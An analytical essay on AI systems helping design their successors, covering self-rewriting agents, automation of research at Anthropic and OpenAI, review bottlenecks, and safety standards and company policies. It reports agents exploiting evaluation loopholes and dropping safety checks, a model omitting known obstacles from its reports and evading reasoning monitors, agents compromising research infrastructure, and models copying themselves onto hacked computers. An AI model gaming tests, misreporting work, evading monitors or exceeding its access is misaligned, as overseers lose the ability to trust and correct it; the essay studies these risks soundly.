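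Something like this may have happened on Polyglot. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to help select it and 30.7% on the full benchmark. A score on 50 tasks can easily be off by seven points in either direction, but picking the top scorer favours agents whose scores are too high.

Loopholes are worse than random errors, because a version that finds one can get a very high score with no real improvement. Suppose one version in a thousand finds a loophole. A run that tests 80 versions has about an 8% chance of including such a version, while a run that tests 5,000 has a 99% chance. The system would then tend to use that version as a parent, because it has the best score. A small pilot could therefore look safe even if the same system would almost certainly find the loophole in a longer run.

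Even a perfectly accurate test of ability will favour dropping a safety check that takes time. Developers can add points for safety, but a large enough gain in ability can outweigh the points lost by dropping the check. It is better to make safety a requirement for every version, however capable. The test should examine how the system behaves, since it could keep the safety check in its code without ever running it.

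Someone also has to revise the tests as the system becomes more capable, because a test that distinguishes weak agents well may be of little use for judging strong ones, and a capable system might behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. If the system revises the tests, it can change its own evaluator, but if people revise them, they first have to notice that a test has stopped working. In the Nemotron competition, people needed a second measure to discover that the test had stopped working.

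An outside evaluator is necessary but not sufficient. Its findings are most convincing when it gathers its own evidence and when developers keep some tests that never influence which version of the system is kept. Developers have to use these tests sparingly, because once they choose between versions based on the results, the tests become part of the selection and are open to the same errors.

### How to find out whether safeguards last

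Published experiments mostly measure whether self-rewriting systems get better at their tasks. To test whether safeguards survive, researchers could give such a system a rule, such as asking before it deletes files, and check after every rewrite whether the rule still works. They would need to vary how the safeguard is implemented. In some runs it could be in code that the agent may edit, in others the score could also reward obeying it, and in others the sandbox could enforce it from outside. They would also need to vary how much of the agent's time the safeguard uses, since there is more to gain from removing one that uses 5% than one that uses none.

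If the only safeguards to disappear were burdensome ones that the tests didn't score, the problem would look like an ordinary engineering mistake, and developers could fix it by testing for what they want to keep. It would be more worrying if safeguards stopped working while the system still passed the tests for them. Repeating the experiment with stronger language models would show whether greater ability makes agents better at preserving safeguards or at getting around them. Researchers should also include systems that retrain their own weights, because results from agents with a fixed model may not apply to them.

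One successful run would be weak evidence that a safeguard survives rewriting. If the safeguard survived 60 independent runs, researchers could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one run in 20, for that system and that number of rewrites. A single Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so 60 consecutive runs would take more than two years, though researchers could run them in parallel.

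An easier first step would be to study old runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine records the code, test results and parent of every agent in its archive. Researchers could use these records to count how often an agent removed a check or a time limit, and to see whether its score rose as a result and whether any descendant restored the safeguard.

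## How much of AI design people still do

In the experiments with self-rewriting programs, people chose the goal, wrote the tests and set the limits before the program started. People still do those things at the companies that build the most capable AI models, and they still decide whether to release the finished model. AI does much of the work in between, and it has taken over writing code and running experiments faster than it has taken over choosing problems.

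Most of the available figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about their own work than outsiders do. But they sell the models in question, and they often used one of their own models for grading.

### Writing code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines added to its production codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may understate Claude's share, because Anthropic's method of crediting lines has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

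People at Anthropic are probably writing much less code than they did in 2024. One employee reported having written none for about five months. An 80% share for AI wouldn't by itself show this, because the total has grown. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so the 20% left to people would be 1.6 times the 2024 amount.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites a finding by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

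OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power, according to the November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, someone who would accept losing 40% of the team must think the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). If output falls less than proportionally, the implied gain is smaller. The two companies asked different questions, but the gap between 1.7 and 4 suggests that even people who use these tools every day don't know how much they help.

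Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring the next model four years closer, because Anthropic wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

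### Running experiments

AI does best when people have already decided what counts as success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but the models can be compared fairly because they all do the same task.

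A more ambitious project, also from April 2026, examined whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak model's own score sets a floor, and the score the strong model reaches after training on correct answers sets a ceiling. The measure of success is

share of the gap closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, closing 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6, and closing 97% would mean 79.4.

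However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents spent ten times as many hours on it as two people working 40 hours each would have. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Part of the 97% may therefore have come from fitting the method to this test, much as the agents in the Nemotron competition raised their internal score far more than their leaderboard score. The study is strong evidence that agents can run a long search towards a fixed target, but weaker evidence that they can find methods that work elsewhere.

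On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as an AI that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate. In the same report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

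By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a wrong approach still adds a full workday to the total.

OpenAI's November update estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that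 looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. At the success rates above, agents given equal numbers of monitoring and software-writing tasks would succeed 52% of the time overall. With three monitoring tasks for every software-writing task, the overall rate would rise to about 66% even if the agents hadn't improved. Researchers may also trust better agents with harder work, in which case the overall rate would understate the progress. Giving old and new agents the same tasks would remove this uncertainty.

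### Choosing problems and next steps

OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind of work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text the agents produced. That fraction probably understates their influence on decisions, because an agent might need only one sentence to recommend dropping a project but thousands of lines to write the code for it.

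Asking researchers where their ideas came from is more direct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes OpenAI's interviews about two of its models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in the later stages of training and in safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

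These interviews suggest that people supplied most of the important ideas, but credit for an idea that came out of a conversation is hard to divide. People may also remember their own contributions better than a program's. One interviewee had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long, while others complained that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

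Anthropic tried to measure how well models choose the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took a detour. It then showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the step from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. With only 129 moments, either figure could easily be off by eight points.

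Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so they don't offer a fair comparison between people and AI. As a check, it also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results together give a rough idea of what it would take for AI to make better choices overall. If a fraction f of all decisions were like the detours and the rest were like the strong moves, Mythos Preview would win

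0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

of the time. That reaches 50% only when f is about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. This ignores ordinary decisions that were neither detours nor especially good, and it assumes that the judge was fair. Still, the test supports using the model as a second opinion much better than it supports letting the model decide alone. A researcher who is about to take a detour doesn't know it yet, so the second opinion would have to be routine.

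OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement reveal little about whether a model can choose research problems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card, or safety report, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. None of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reached that rating in July. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the same rating from the card and lists the tests, which include finding out why an experiment failed, making a calculation run faster on an OpenAI chip and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. In each test, people set the task and the measure of success. A model could therefore earn the rating through skill at research tasks without being able to decide what research to do.

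Anthropic replies that even if Claude never learns to choose directions well, people can set them while Claude does the rest, so each person can steer far more work than before. This is convincing as long as there are plenty of good directions. Anthropic reports that its staff now have many more ideas than they can pursue. That makes choosing well more important, because every poor project uses computing power that a good one could have used.

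### Whether better models speed up work on their successors

An AI could do most of the work on its successor without setting off the accelerating series of redesigns that Good and Yudkowsky describe. Whether the redesigns accelerate depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose that money, chips and human ideas would raise AI's ability by b points a year on some scale, and that every point gained leads, through better research tools, to g further points. Those lead to more points in turn, so the total is

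b + gb + g²b + … = b / (1 − g)

If g is 0.1, AI's help adds about 11% to the pace of research. If g is 0.5, the pace doubles. As g approaches 1, the pace grows without limit, and at 1 or above, improvement could continue without further outside help. The model is simplified, with a constant g and no delays, but it shows that AI can speed up research considerably while the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself.

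Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI ability. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of this index. Epoch AI estimates that progress since late 2024 has been 14 points a year. If AI's help accounted for the whole difference and for none of the slower rate, g would be 1 − 14/16.4, or about 0.15.

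Neither assumption is quite right. AI was already helping researchers in 2024 and 2025, which would make the true g higher, but OpenAI also gained computing power, which would make it lower. The two figures also come from different versions of the index. Even so, only a very large error would bring g near 1. For g to be 0.5, OpenAI's pace without AI's help would have to be only 8.2 points a year.

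OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also gives automation a minor role in the company's faster progress in 2026. He attributes the progress mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He is in a good position to know, but even he would have trouble separating these causes. For example, OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

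Anthropic's seemingly stronger evidence is that the length of task AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It gives three examples. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take 12 hours. The length doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Claude did little of Anthropic's coding in the first year and much more in the second. Three models can't establish a trend, but if Claude's help were already driving the acceleration, progress should have been faster in the second year.

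This evidence describes the past, and agents have taken on much more work very recently. Infobae reports that by October each OpenAI researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. Most of the effect on new models may still be to come. Pachocki thinks that AI could help discover pretraining improvements as early as 2027, and that models might then advance faster than the techniques for understanding and supervising them.

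### When review is slower than production

People at both companies still decide which models to release. These decisions can take weeks, so it doesn't matter much that agents write code faster than anyone can read it. But the people deciding rely on test results, and agents increasingly write the tests, run them and summarise the results.

thezvi quotes a warning about this from OpenAI's system card. A model could alter the results of an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm. If it got past automatic checks and human review, it could weaken the safety measures for later models. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work, and better in some tests at evading monitors that read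 its written reasoning. Reviewers who depend on an agent's own summary are therefore relying on something that got less trustworthy from one version to the next.

Slow reviewers can still have full control if unreviewed work has to wait. Suppose agents finish 500 changes a day and people can check 400 properly. After 50 working days, 5,000 changes would be waiting. The backlog would be annoying and expensive, but nothing unchecked would have gone into use. People lose control when managers clear the backlog by letting changes through with little or no review.

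On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks, it also stopped one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. People had the power to stop the agents, but they used it only after the agents had done something wrong.

In August, OpenAI required its staff to run Astra in a more secure environment. Over the next week, the computing power they used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but they made up for about 85% of the drop by using other models more. This was a sensible result if the other models were less dangerous, but it means that a rule for one model may redirect research without reducing the amount of work reviewers have to check.

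Companies can also use AI to review AI, as Anthropic does with its code. Anthropic tested its Claude reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website, which the company's engineers had missed. But an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, especially if both are versions of the same model. The practice is spreading to training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model to have other models play a significant part in supervising its training.

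People can also keep up by checking a random sample of changes, which works well for catching common mistakes but badly for rare, serious ones. If they check 5% of changes and notice 80% of the faults in those, they have a 4% chance of catching any particular fault. If agents make the same kind of mistake 50 times, the reviewers have an 87% chance of finding at least one example, and can then look for the others. But they have a 96% chance of missing a single change that disables a safety test.

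Reviewers can do better by checking the most important changes first. If 3% of changes affect the safety tests, the monitoring systems or the agents' permissions, people could check all of those and have two-fifths of their reviewing time left to sample the rest. They would miss some indirect routes, such as training data that makes the next model behave differently. Even so, human approval would mean much more than if people glanced at everything, without requiring them to read as fast as agents write.

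### What outsiders could measure

Outside researchers have started to get the access they would need. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended). This would let them test how well human review works, for example by planting faults. They would need further experiments to find out how much of the research AI does and how much it speeds things up.

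Assessors could turn OpenAI's survey question into a real trial by randomly choosing research projects to go without the newest agents for three months, then comparing them with projects that kept the agents and had the same computing power. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × (s/d)² projects, where s is how much results normally vary and d is the difference the assessors want to detect. If results typically vary by 50% of the average, detecting a 50% gain in output would take 16 projects in each group, while detecting a 20% gain would take 100. A company could therefore test with fairly few projects whether its agents really multiply output by four.

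To find out who supplies the important ideas, assessors could record who proposed each change before anyone knew whether it would work. After training, they could remove the changes one at a time from a smaller version of the model and measure how much worse it became. If people had proposed 10% of the changes but those changes accounted for 80% of the improvement, "AI does 90% of the work" would be accurate as a count of changes but misleading about who supplied the important ideas. Some changes work only in combination, so assessors would have to test those in groups.

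Anthropic's test of research judgement also needs a fairer version. Assessors could stop research sessions at random moments, rather than moments chosen with hindsight, and ask both the researcher and the model for a next step. They could then try both steps and have the results compared by people who don't know who suggested which. If the model's steps were regularly better, people would have lost their main remaining advantage, but if they were better only when researchers were already stuck, the model would still be an assistant.

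The feedback is the hardest thing to measure, but assessors could estimate g fairly directly by giving an older model and a newer one the same starting point and computing budget, and asking each to train a successor without human help. Suppose the newer model is 10 points more capable. If its successor were one point better than the older model's successor, g would be about 0.1. If it were 10 points better, g would be about 1, and improvement could sustain itself. Assessors would need to repeat the test with each generation, because a low result in 2026 would not rule out a high one in 2027.

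## Where standards, laws and company policies draw the line

Standards bodies, governments and AI companies have had to write rules without waiting for experiments like these. Rules for machinery, aircraft and medical devices mostly depend on whether a product has changed since it was approved, while company policies on AI research mostly depend on what a model can do, whether or not its design has changed.

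### Replicators that must not evolve

The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* grew out of a workshop on molecular nanotechnology in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The June 2000 version is stricter about copying than about evolution. Artificial replicators "must not" be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines only discourage evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system and mutation outside a sealed laboratory.

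The 2004 version of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* goes further. It says companies should avoid self-replicating machines except in approved and controlled circumstances, and that any such machines should be "incapable of evolutionary change".

Both versions recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error ruins it. Suppose a plain blueprint gives the length of a rod as 40 nanometres, or 101000 in binary. One flipped bit could change this to 101001, or 41 nanometres, and the machine might still work. With a suitable cipher, one flipped bit scrambles all the data processed with it, so the decoded instructions are nonsense. This should work for a developmental recipe as well as for a blueprint, so it is a good answer to the worry that a small change in a compressed genome could produce many coordinated changes in the body.

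Like a checksum, encryption does much less to stop deliberate redesign, because a machine that holds the key can encrypt an edited blueprint. Designers could instead use digital signatures. People would keep the secret key for signing blueprints, and the machine would carry only the public key for checking them. The machine could then copy an approved design but couldn't approve a new one. This safeguard would work only if the machine couldn't build offspring that skipped the check.

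Both versions of the guidelines allow people to change the design, and neither includes an instruction to seek new approval for the change. The 2004 version is also a self-assessment form, on which a company gives itself 0 to 5 points for each of eight industry guidelines. A company could therefore score 0 for preventing evolution and still get 35 out of 40. A pass mark on that one item would be more useful than the total.

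In the draft sixth version of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) focuses more on where the design is stored. He defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions for building devices like itself. A constructor that receives its instructions by broadcast falls outside this definition, even if it can make copies under outside control.

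The guidelines never became law. Freitas and Merkle, who wanted a legal ban on replicators that can evolve, describe a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2003. The bill called for a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed standards, including rules on encryption and on releasing them into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

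Jacobstein defends voluntary rules by citing the US guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed even though they didn't have to. He also argues that a ban which stopped 99.99% of developers would leave the technology to the other 0.01%. This is a fair objection to bans, but it also applies to voluntary rules, since a group that wanted to build a dangerous replicator would ignore them.

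### Safety software that must not rearrange itself

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding.

The software part of the 2010 edition covers *dynamic reconfiguration*, in which a system responds to a fault by rearranging its functions on the hardware that still works. It makes no recommendation for or against this at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. It gives the same ratings to AI that corrects faults.

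Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, that when the standard labels a measure "not recommended", it strongly advises against the measure and expects anyone who uses it to justify the choice. She nevertheless reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI. Training data specify an AI system's job only implicitly, engineers can't review its workings as they would ordinary code, and it may behave unexpectedly if the data were incomplete. These objections also apply to a network with frozen weights, so fixing a design isn't enough if nobody understands it. Lundteigen adds that the standards bodies published a technical document in 2024 on possible ways to use AI in safety functions and are developing it into a formal standard.

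Under The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), assessors of ordinary software check that the design restricts how the software reassigns memory and other resources while it runs, for example by allowing this only during start-up. Users may adjust a few settings, such as the level at which an alarm sounds, but they can't modify the embedded software.

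Engineers can change the software through a controlled procedure, and IEC (2010) has a separate clause on software modification. Lundteigen says the purpose of reviewing a change is to find any reason not to make it. Even a new pressure setting may require engineers to revisit the original hazard analysis. Reviewers must be more independent at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). According to the 61508 Association's guide, the independent assessor who reviews the plan for validating the software should be a separate person at SIL 1, a separate department at SIL 2 and a separate organisation at SIL 3 and 4.

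Keeping a design fixed also lets evidence of its reliability accumulate, such as records of how often a device fails in use. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from the certification company exida that 30 million hours of operation, across at least ten applications, would be enough. A thousand devices would need 3.4 years to reach that total, and a software upgrade could invalidate the record. If the software changed every month, those thousand devices would collect only about 730,000 hours on each version, or 2.4% of the target. Assessors may count several versions as one, but the 61508 Association requires a quantitative justification, which would be very hard to produce for a system that kept redesigning itself.

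### Aircraft models that stop learning before take-off

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 on "Level 1 and 2" machine learning, which covers systems that assist or work with people. The paper assumes that developers train a model on the ground and freeze it before approval, and it excludes models that keep learning in operation. It is non-binding guidance for applicants.

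Developers can still retrain the model, but doing so changes an approved design, so the EU's ordinary certification rules apply. Under those rules, a change is major if it appreciably affects airworthiness and minor otherwise. An approved design organisation may have the authority to accept a minor change itself, while the agency is usually more closely involved in major changes.

The case for freezing is especially strong in aviation. Every aircraft of a type can carry the same tested model, and investigators can rerun it after an accident. If 500 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there could soon be 500 different models, and a test of one would be weaker evidence about the others. But a frozen model can't adapt to an ageing sensor until somebody retrains it and gets the change approved.

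### Medical software with an approved plan for changing

Medical software often improves as developers collect more patient data, so reviewing every significant update from scratch would be slow. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise certain future changes along with the device. The FDA calls the document that describes these changes a *predetermined change control plan*.

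FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 explains what a predetermined change control plan for AI medical device software should contain. The manufacturer describes the intended changes and how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new submission.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. In testing, the software finds 92% of collapsed lungs and raises false alarms on 10% of other images. The company's plan lets it retrain the model on images from new brands of X-ray machine. A new version must do at least as well on both measures when tested on 400 images with a collapsed lung and 1,600 without.

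1. The company retrains the model on images from a new machine. It now finds 94% of collapsed lungs, with 9% false alarms. This passes, so the company records the results, informs users as the plan requires and releases the update.
2. The next version finds 95%, but false alarms rise to 13%. It fails, so the old version stays in use. The company can't decide afterwards that the extra false alarms are worth it, because loosening the test would change the plan and would generally need a new submission.
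3. The company wants the software to read children's X-rays as well. This changes the patients for whom the device is intended and is outside the plan, so the company has to apply for a new review, even if it hasn't altered a single weight.

As the last step shows, a model with a fixed design can become riskier when people use it for something new.

The test in the plan could also be too easy to pass by luck. A retrained model that really finds only 90% of collapsed lungs would still have about a 10% chance of scoring 92% or more on 400 images of collapsed lungs. If the company tried 20 equally weak versions, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is almost 90%. A better plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images for the final decision.

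The FDA's guidance allows a plan to include updates that software makes automatically as well as updates that people make. The set of permitted changes and the method for checking them must stay fixed. This is sensible when developers can describe the changes beforehand. It would be hard to apply to a system that invents new ways to improve itself, because nobody could list those changes or know which tests they needed.

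### The EU's exception for planned changes

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Broadly, this is a later change that either alters the purpose the system was assessed for, or affects whether it meets the requirements and wasn't planned by the provider in the original assessment.

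Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider of the ranking software could therefore plan monthly updates for new job descriptions, with limits on how much the software's error rates may differ between men and women. The provider would need a new assessment if it wanted the software to decide whom to dismiss.

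A company other than the provider takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. This is useful when software passes from one company to another, because a customer that rebuilds the product can't rely on the original assessment.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 10²⁵. This rough test is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used rather than how much the model's abilities changed. A better scaffold, meaning the software built around a model, could make the model much more capable without using any training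 computation.

The Act's recital 110 lists models that copy themselves and models that train other models as related risks, but doesn't set separate limits for them. The rules on substantial modification therefore remain about products and don't specify how much of a product's design an AI may do.

### Principles for self-improving AI

Copying and self-improvement also appear together in the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference the Future of Life Institute organised in January 2017. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively or copy themselves, if this could rapidly increase their "quality or quantity". The increase in quality is the danger that Good and Yudkowsky described, and the increase in quantity is the danger of many identical copies. It is reasonable to group the two because both can happen faster than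 people respond. But the principle doesn't specify the measures, who should approve a change, or what rate of increase is too fast.

In March 2024, AI scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing signed a statement that set a clearer limit. Under it, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit covers both making exact copies and designing new AI systems of similar or greater abilities.

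This rule is useful because nobody has to predict how dangerous a particular redesign will be before asking for approval. It also covers a successor that is no better than the original, which might still lack a safeguard. The main difficulty is deciding what people have to approve. Ordinary software already starts extra copies of a chatbot when more customers arrive. A sensible reading would let people approve this in advance, with a maximum number of copies and a list of permitted computers. Advance permission for self-improvement would be much harder to write, for the same reason an FDA plan would be.

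### Company thresholds for AI research

AI companies set capability thresholds for their models and promise extra precautions when a model reaches one. They revise these policies often, so each threshold below comes from the policy version named.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. High requires stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

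The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, also had two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. For models that reached the lower threshold, Anthropic promised stronger security and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals.

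Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets separate thresholds for accelerating AI research and for automating it. A model reaches the first if people have used it to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the historical rate. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at a similar cost.

In the simple model of AI speeding up its own development, doubling the pace of progress corresponds to a feedback, g, of 0.5 and a fivefold increase to 0.8, if only AI's help has changed. Both are below 1, the level at which the process becomes self-sustaining, so in this model the companies would have some warning if they measured the increase promptly. But OpenAI's fivefold test requires months of evidence, and at that pace four months would bring as much progress as 20 months at the old rate.

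The companies' older policies gave self-copying more prominence. OpenAI's 2023 framework grouped it with automated AI research under "model autonomy", and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a threshold for models that could rent computers and run copies of themselves. By 2025 OpenAI had moved autonomous replication to a list of topics for further research, Google DeepMind had dropped its threshold, and Anthropic had replaced its own with a checkpoint for general software skills.

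Separating the two abilities makes sense, because a model could be good at research and bad at hacking, or the reverse. Giving self-copying less weight is harder to defend after the experiments by Air and colleagues, in which models set up working copies of themselves on computers they had broken into.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What must stay fixed | Who may change it | What calls for a new review | Copying and self-improvement |
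|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, 2004 | A replicator's blueprint | Its developers | No rule for redesigns | Separate rules for copying and evolution |
| IEC 61508, 2010 | Safety software while it runs | Engineers, through a set procedure | A change to the safety software | No specific rule for either |
| EASA guidance, 2024 | The trained model in operation | Its developers | A retrained model | Excludes learning in operation, no rule on copying |
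| FDA change plans | The permitted changes and their tests | The manufacturer, or software that follows the plan | A significant change outside the plan | No specific rule for either |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance and intended purpose | The provider, or another company that takes on its duties | A substantial modification | No specific rule for either |
| Asilomar principle 22, 2017 | Nothing specific | Not stated | Not stated | Grouped |
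| Beijing statement, 2024 | Human control of copying and improvement | People, or AI with their approval and help | Any copy or successor that the AI makes | Distinguished, with one rule for both |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No particular design | The company | High or Critical ability in AI research | Separated |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No particular design | The company | Automating a junior researcher, or a dramatic speedup | Separated |
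| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No particular design | The company | A large speedup, or automating a research team | Separated |

### A frozen model that helps design its successor

Suppose an AI company freezes a model's weights and runs 1,000 copies of it for six months. The copies never change their own weights, but they propose changes to the next model, test them in small experiments and write most of the training code. Staff choose the goals and approve the final training run.

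The model would count as a fixed product under the Foresight guidelines' rule against evolution, because all 1,000 copies are identical and none passes on a mutation. It isn't even an autonomous replicator by Jacobstein's definition, because it can't build the computers it runs on. It also counts as fixed under EASA's distinction, since it has finished learning. These rules were designed to keep a tested machine the same, and they do that here, but they don't cover the model's influence on its successor.

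The FDA's rules would apply only if a manufacturer put the successor into a medical device. The manufacturer would then have to show that the change followed its plan or apply for a new review, whoever had designed the successor. The EU AI Act similarly excludes most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Waiting until then avoids wasting effort on reviewing experimental models, most of which never reach a customer. But it is a serious weakness if the danger arises inside the company, for example because a copy tampers with the successor's safety tests.

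IEC 61508 is more useful here because it treats software tools as a possible source of faults in the product. The 61508 Association explains that a tool's classification depends on its purpose and on what could happen if its output were wrong. If the successor were going to control a safety valve, engineers would have to consider the frozen model as a design tool. An AI company could apply the same rule to any important successor, checking the model's work more carefully when the model wrote the safety tests than when it wrote a chart-drawing program, even though the weights were the same.

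Principle 22 might apply, but it covers only systems "designed to" improve themselves recursively. The company could argue that it designed a general coding assistant and only later used it for AI research. A rule about how people use a system would avoid this argument.

The Beijing statement clearly covers the successor, because it would be a new AI system of similar or greater abilities. The staff's approval and help would probably make the project acceptable. It is less clear whether one approval at the start would cover six months of experiments. If the copies trained 3,000 small models in that time, approving each one would require about 16 decisions a day. The company could reasonably ask for approval only when a model exceeded a set size or gained access to new tools.

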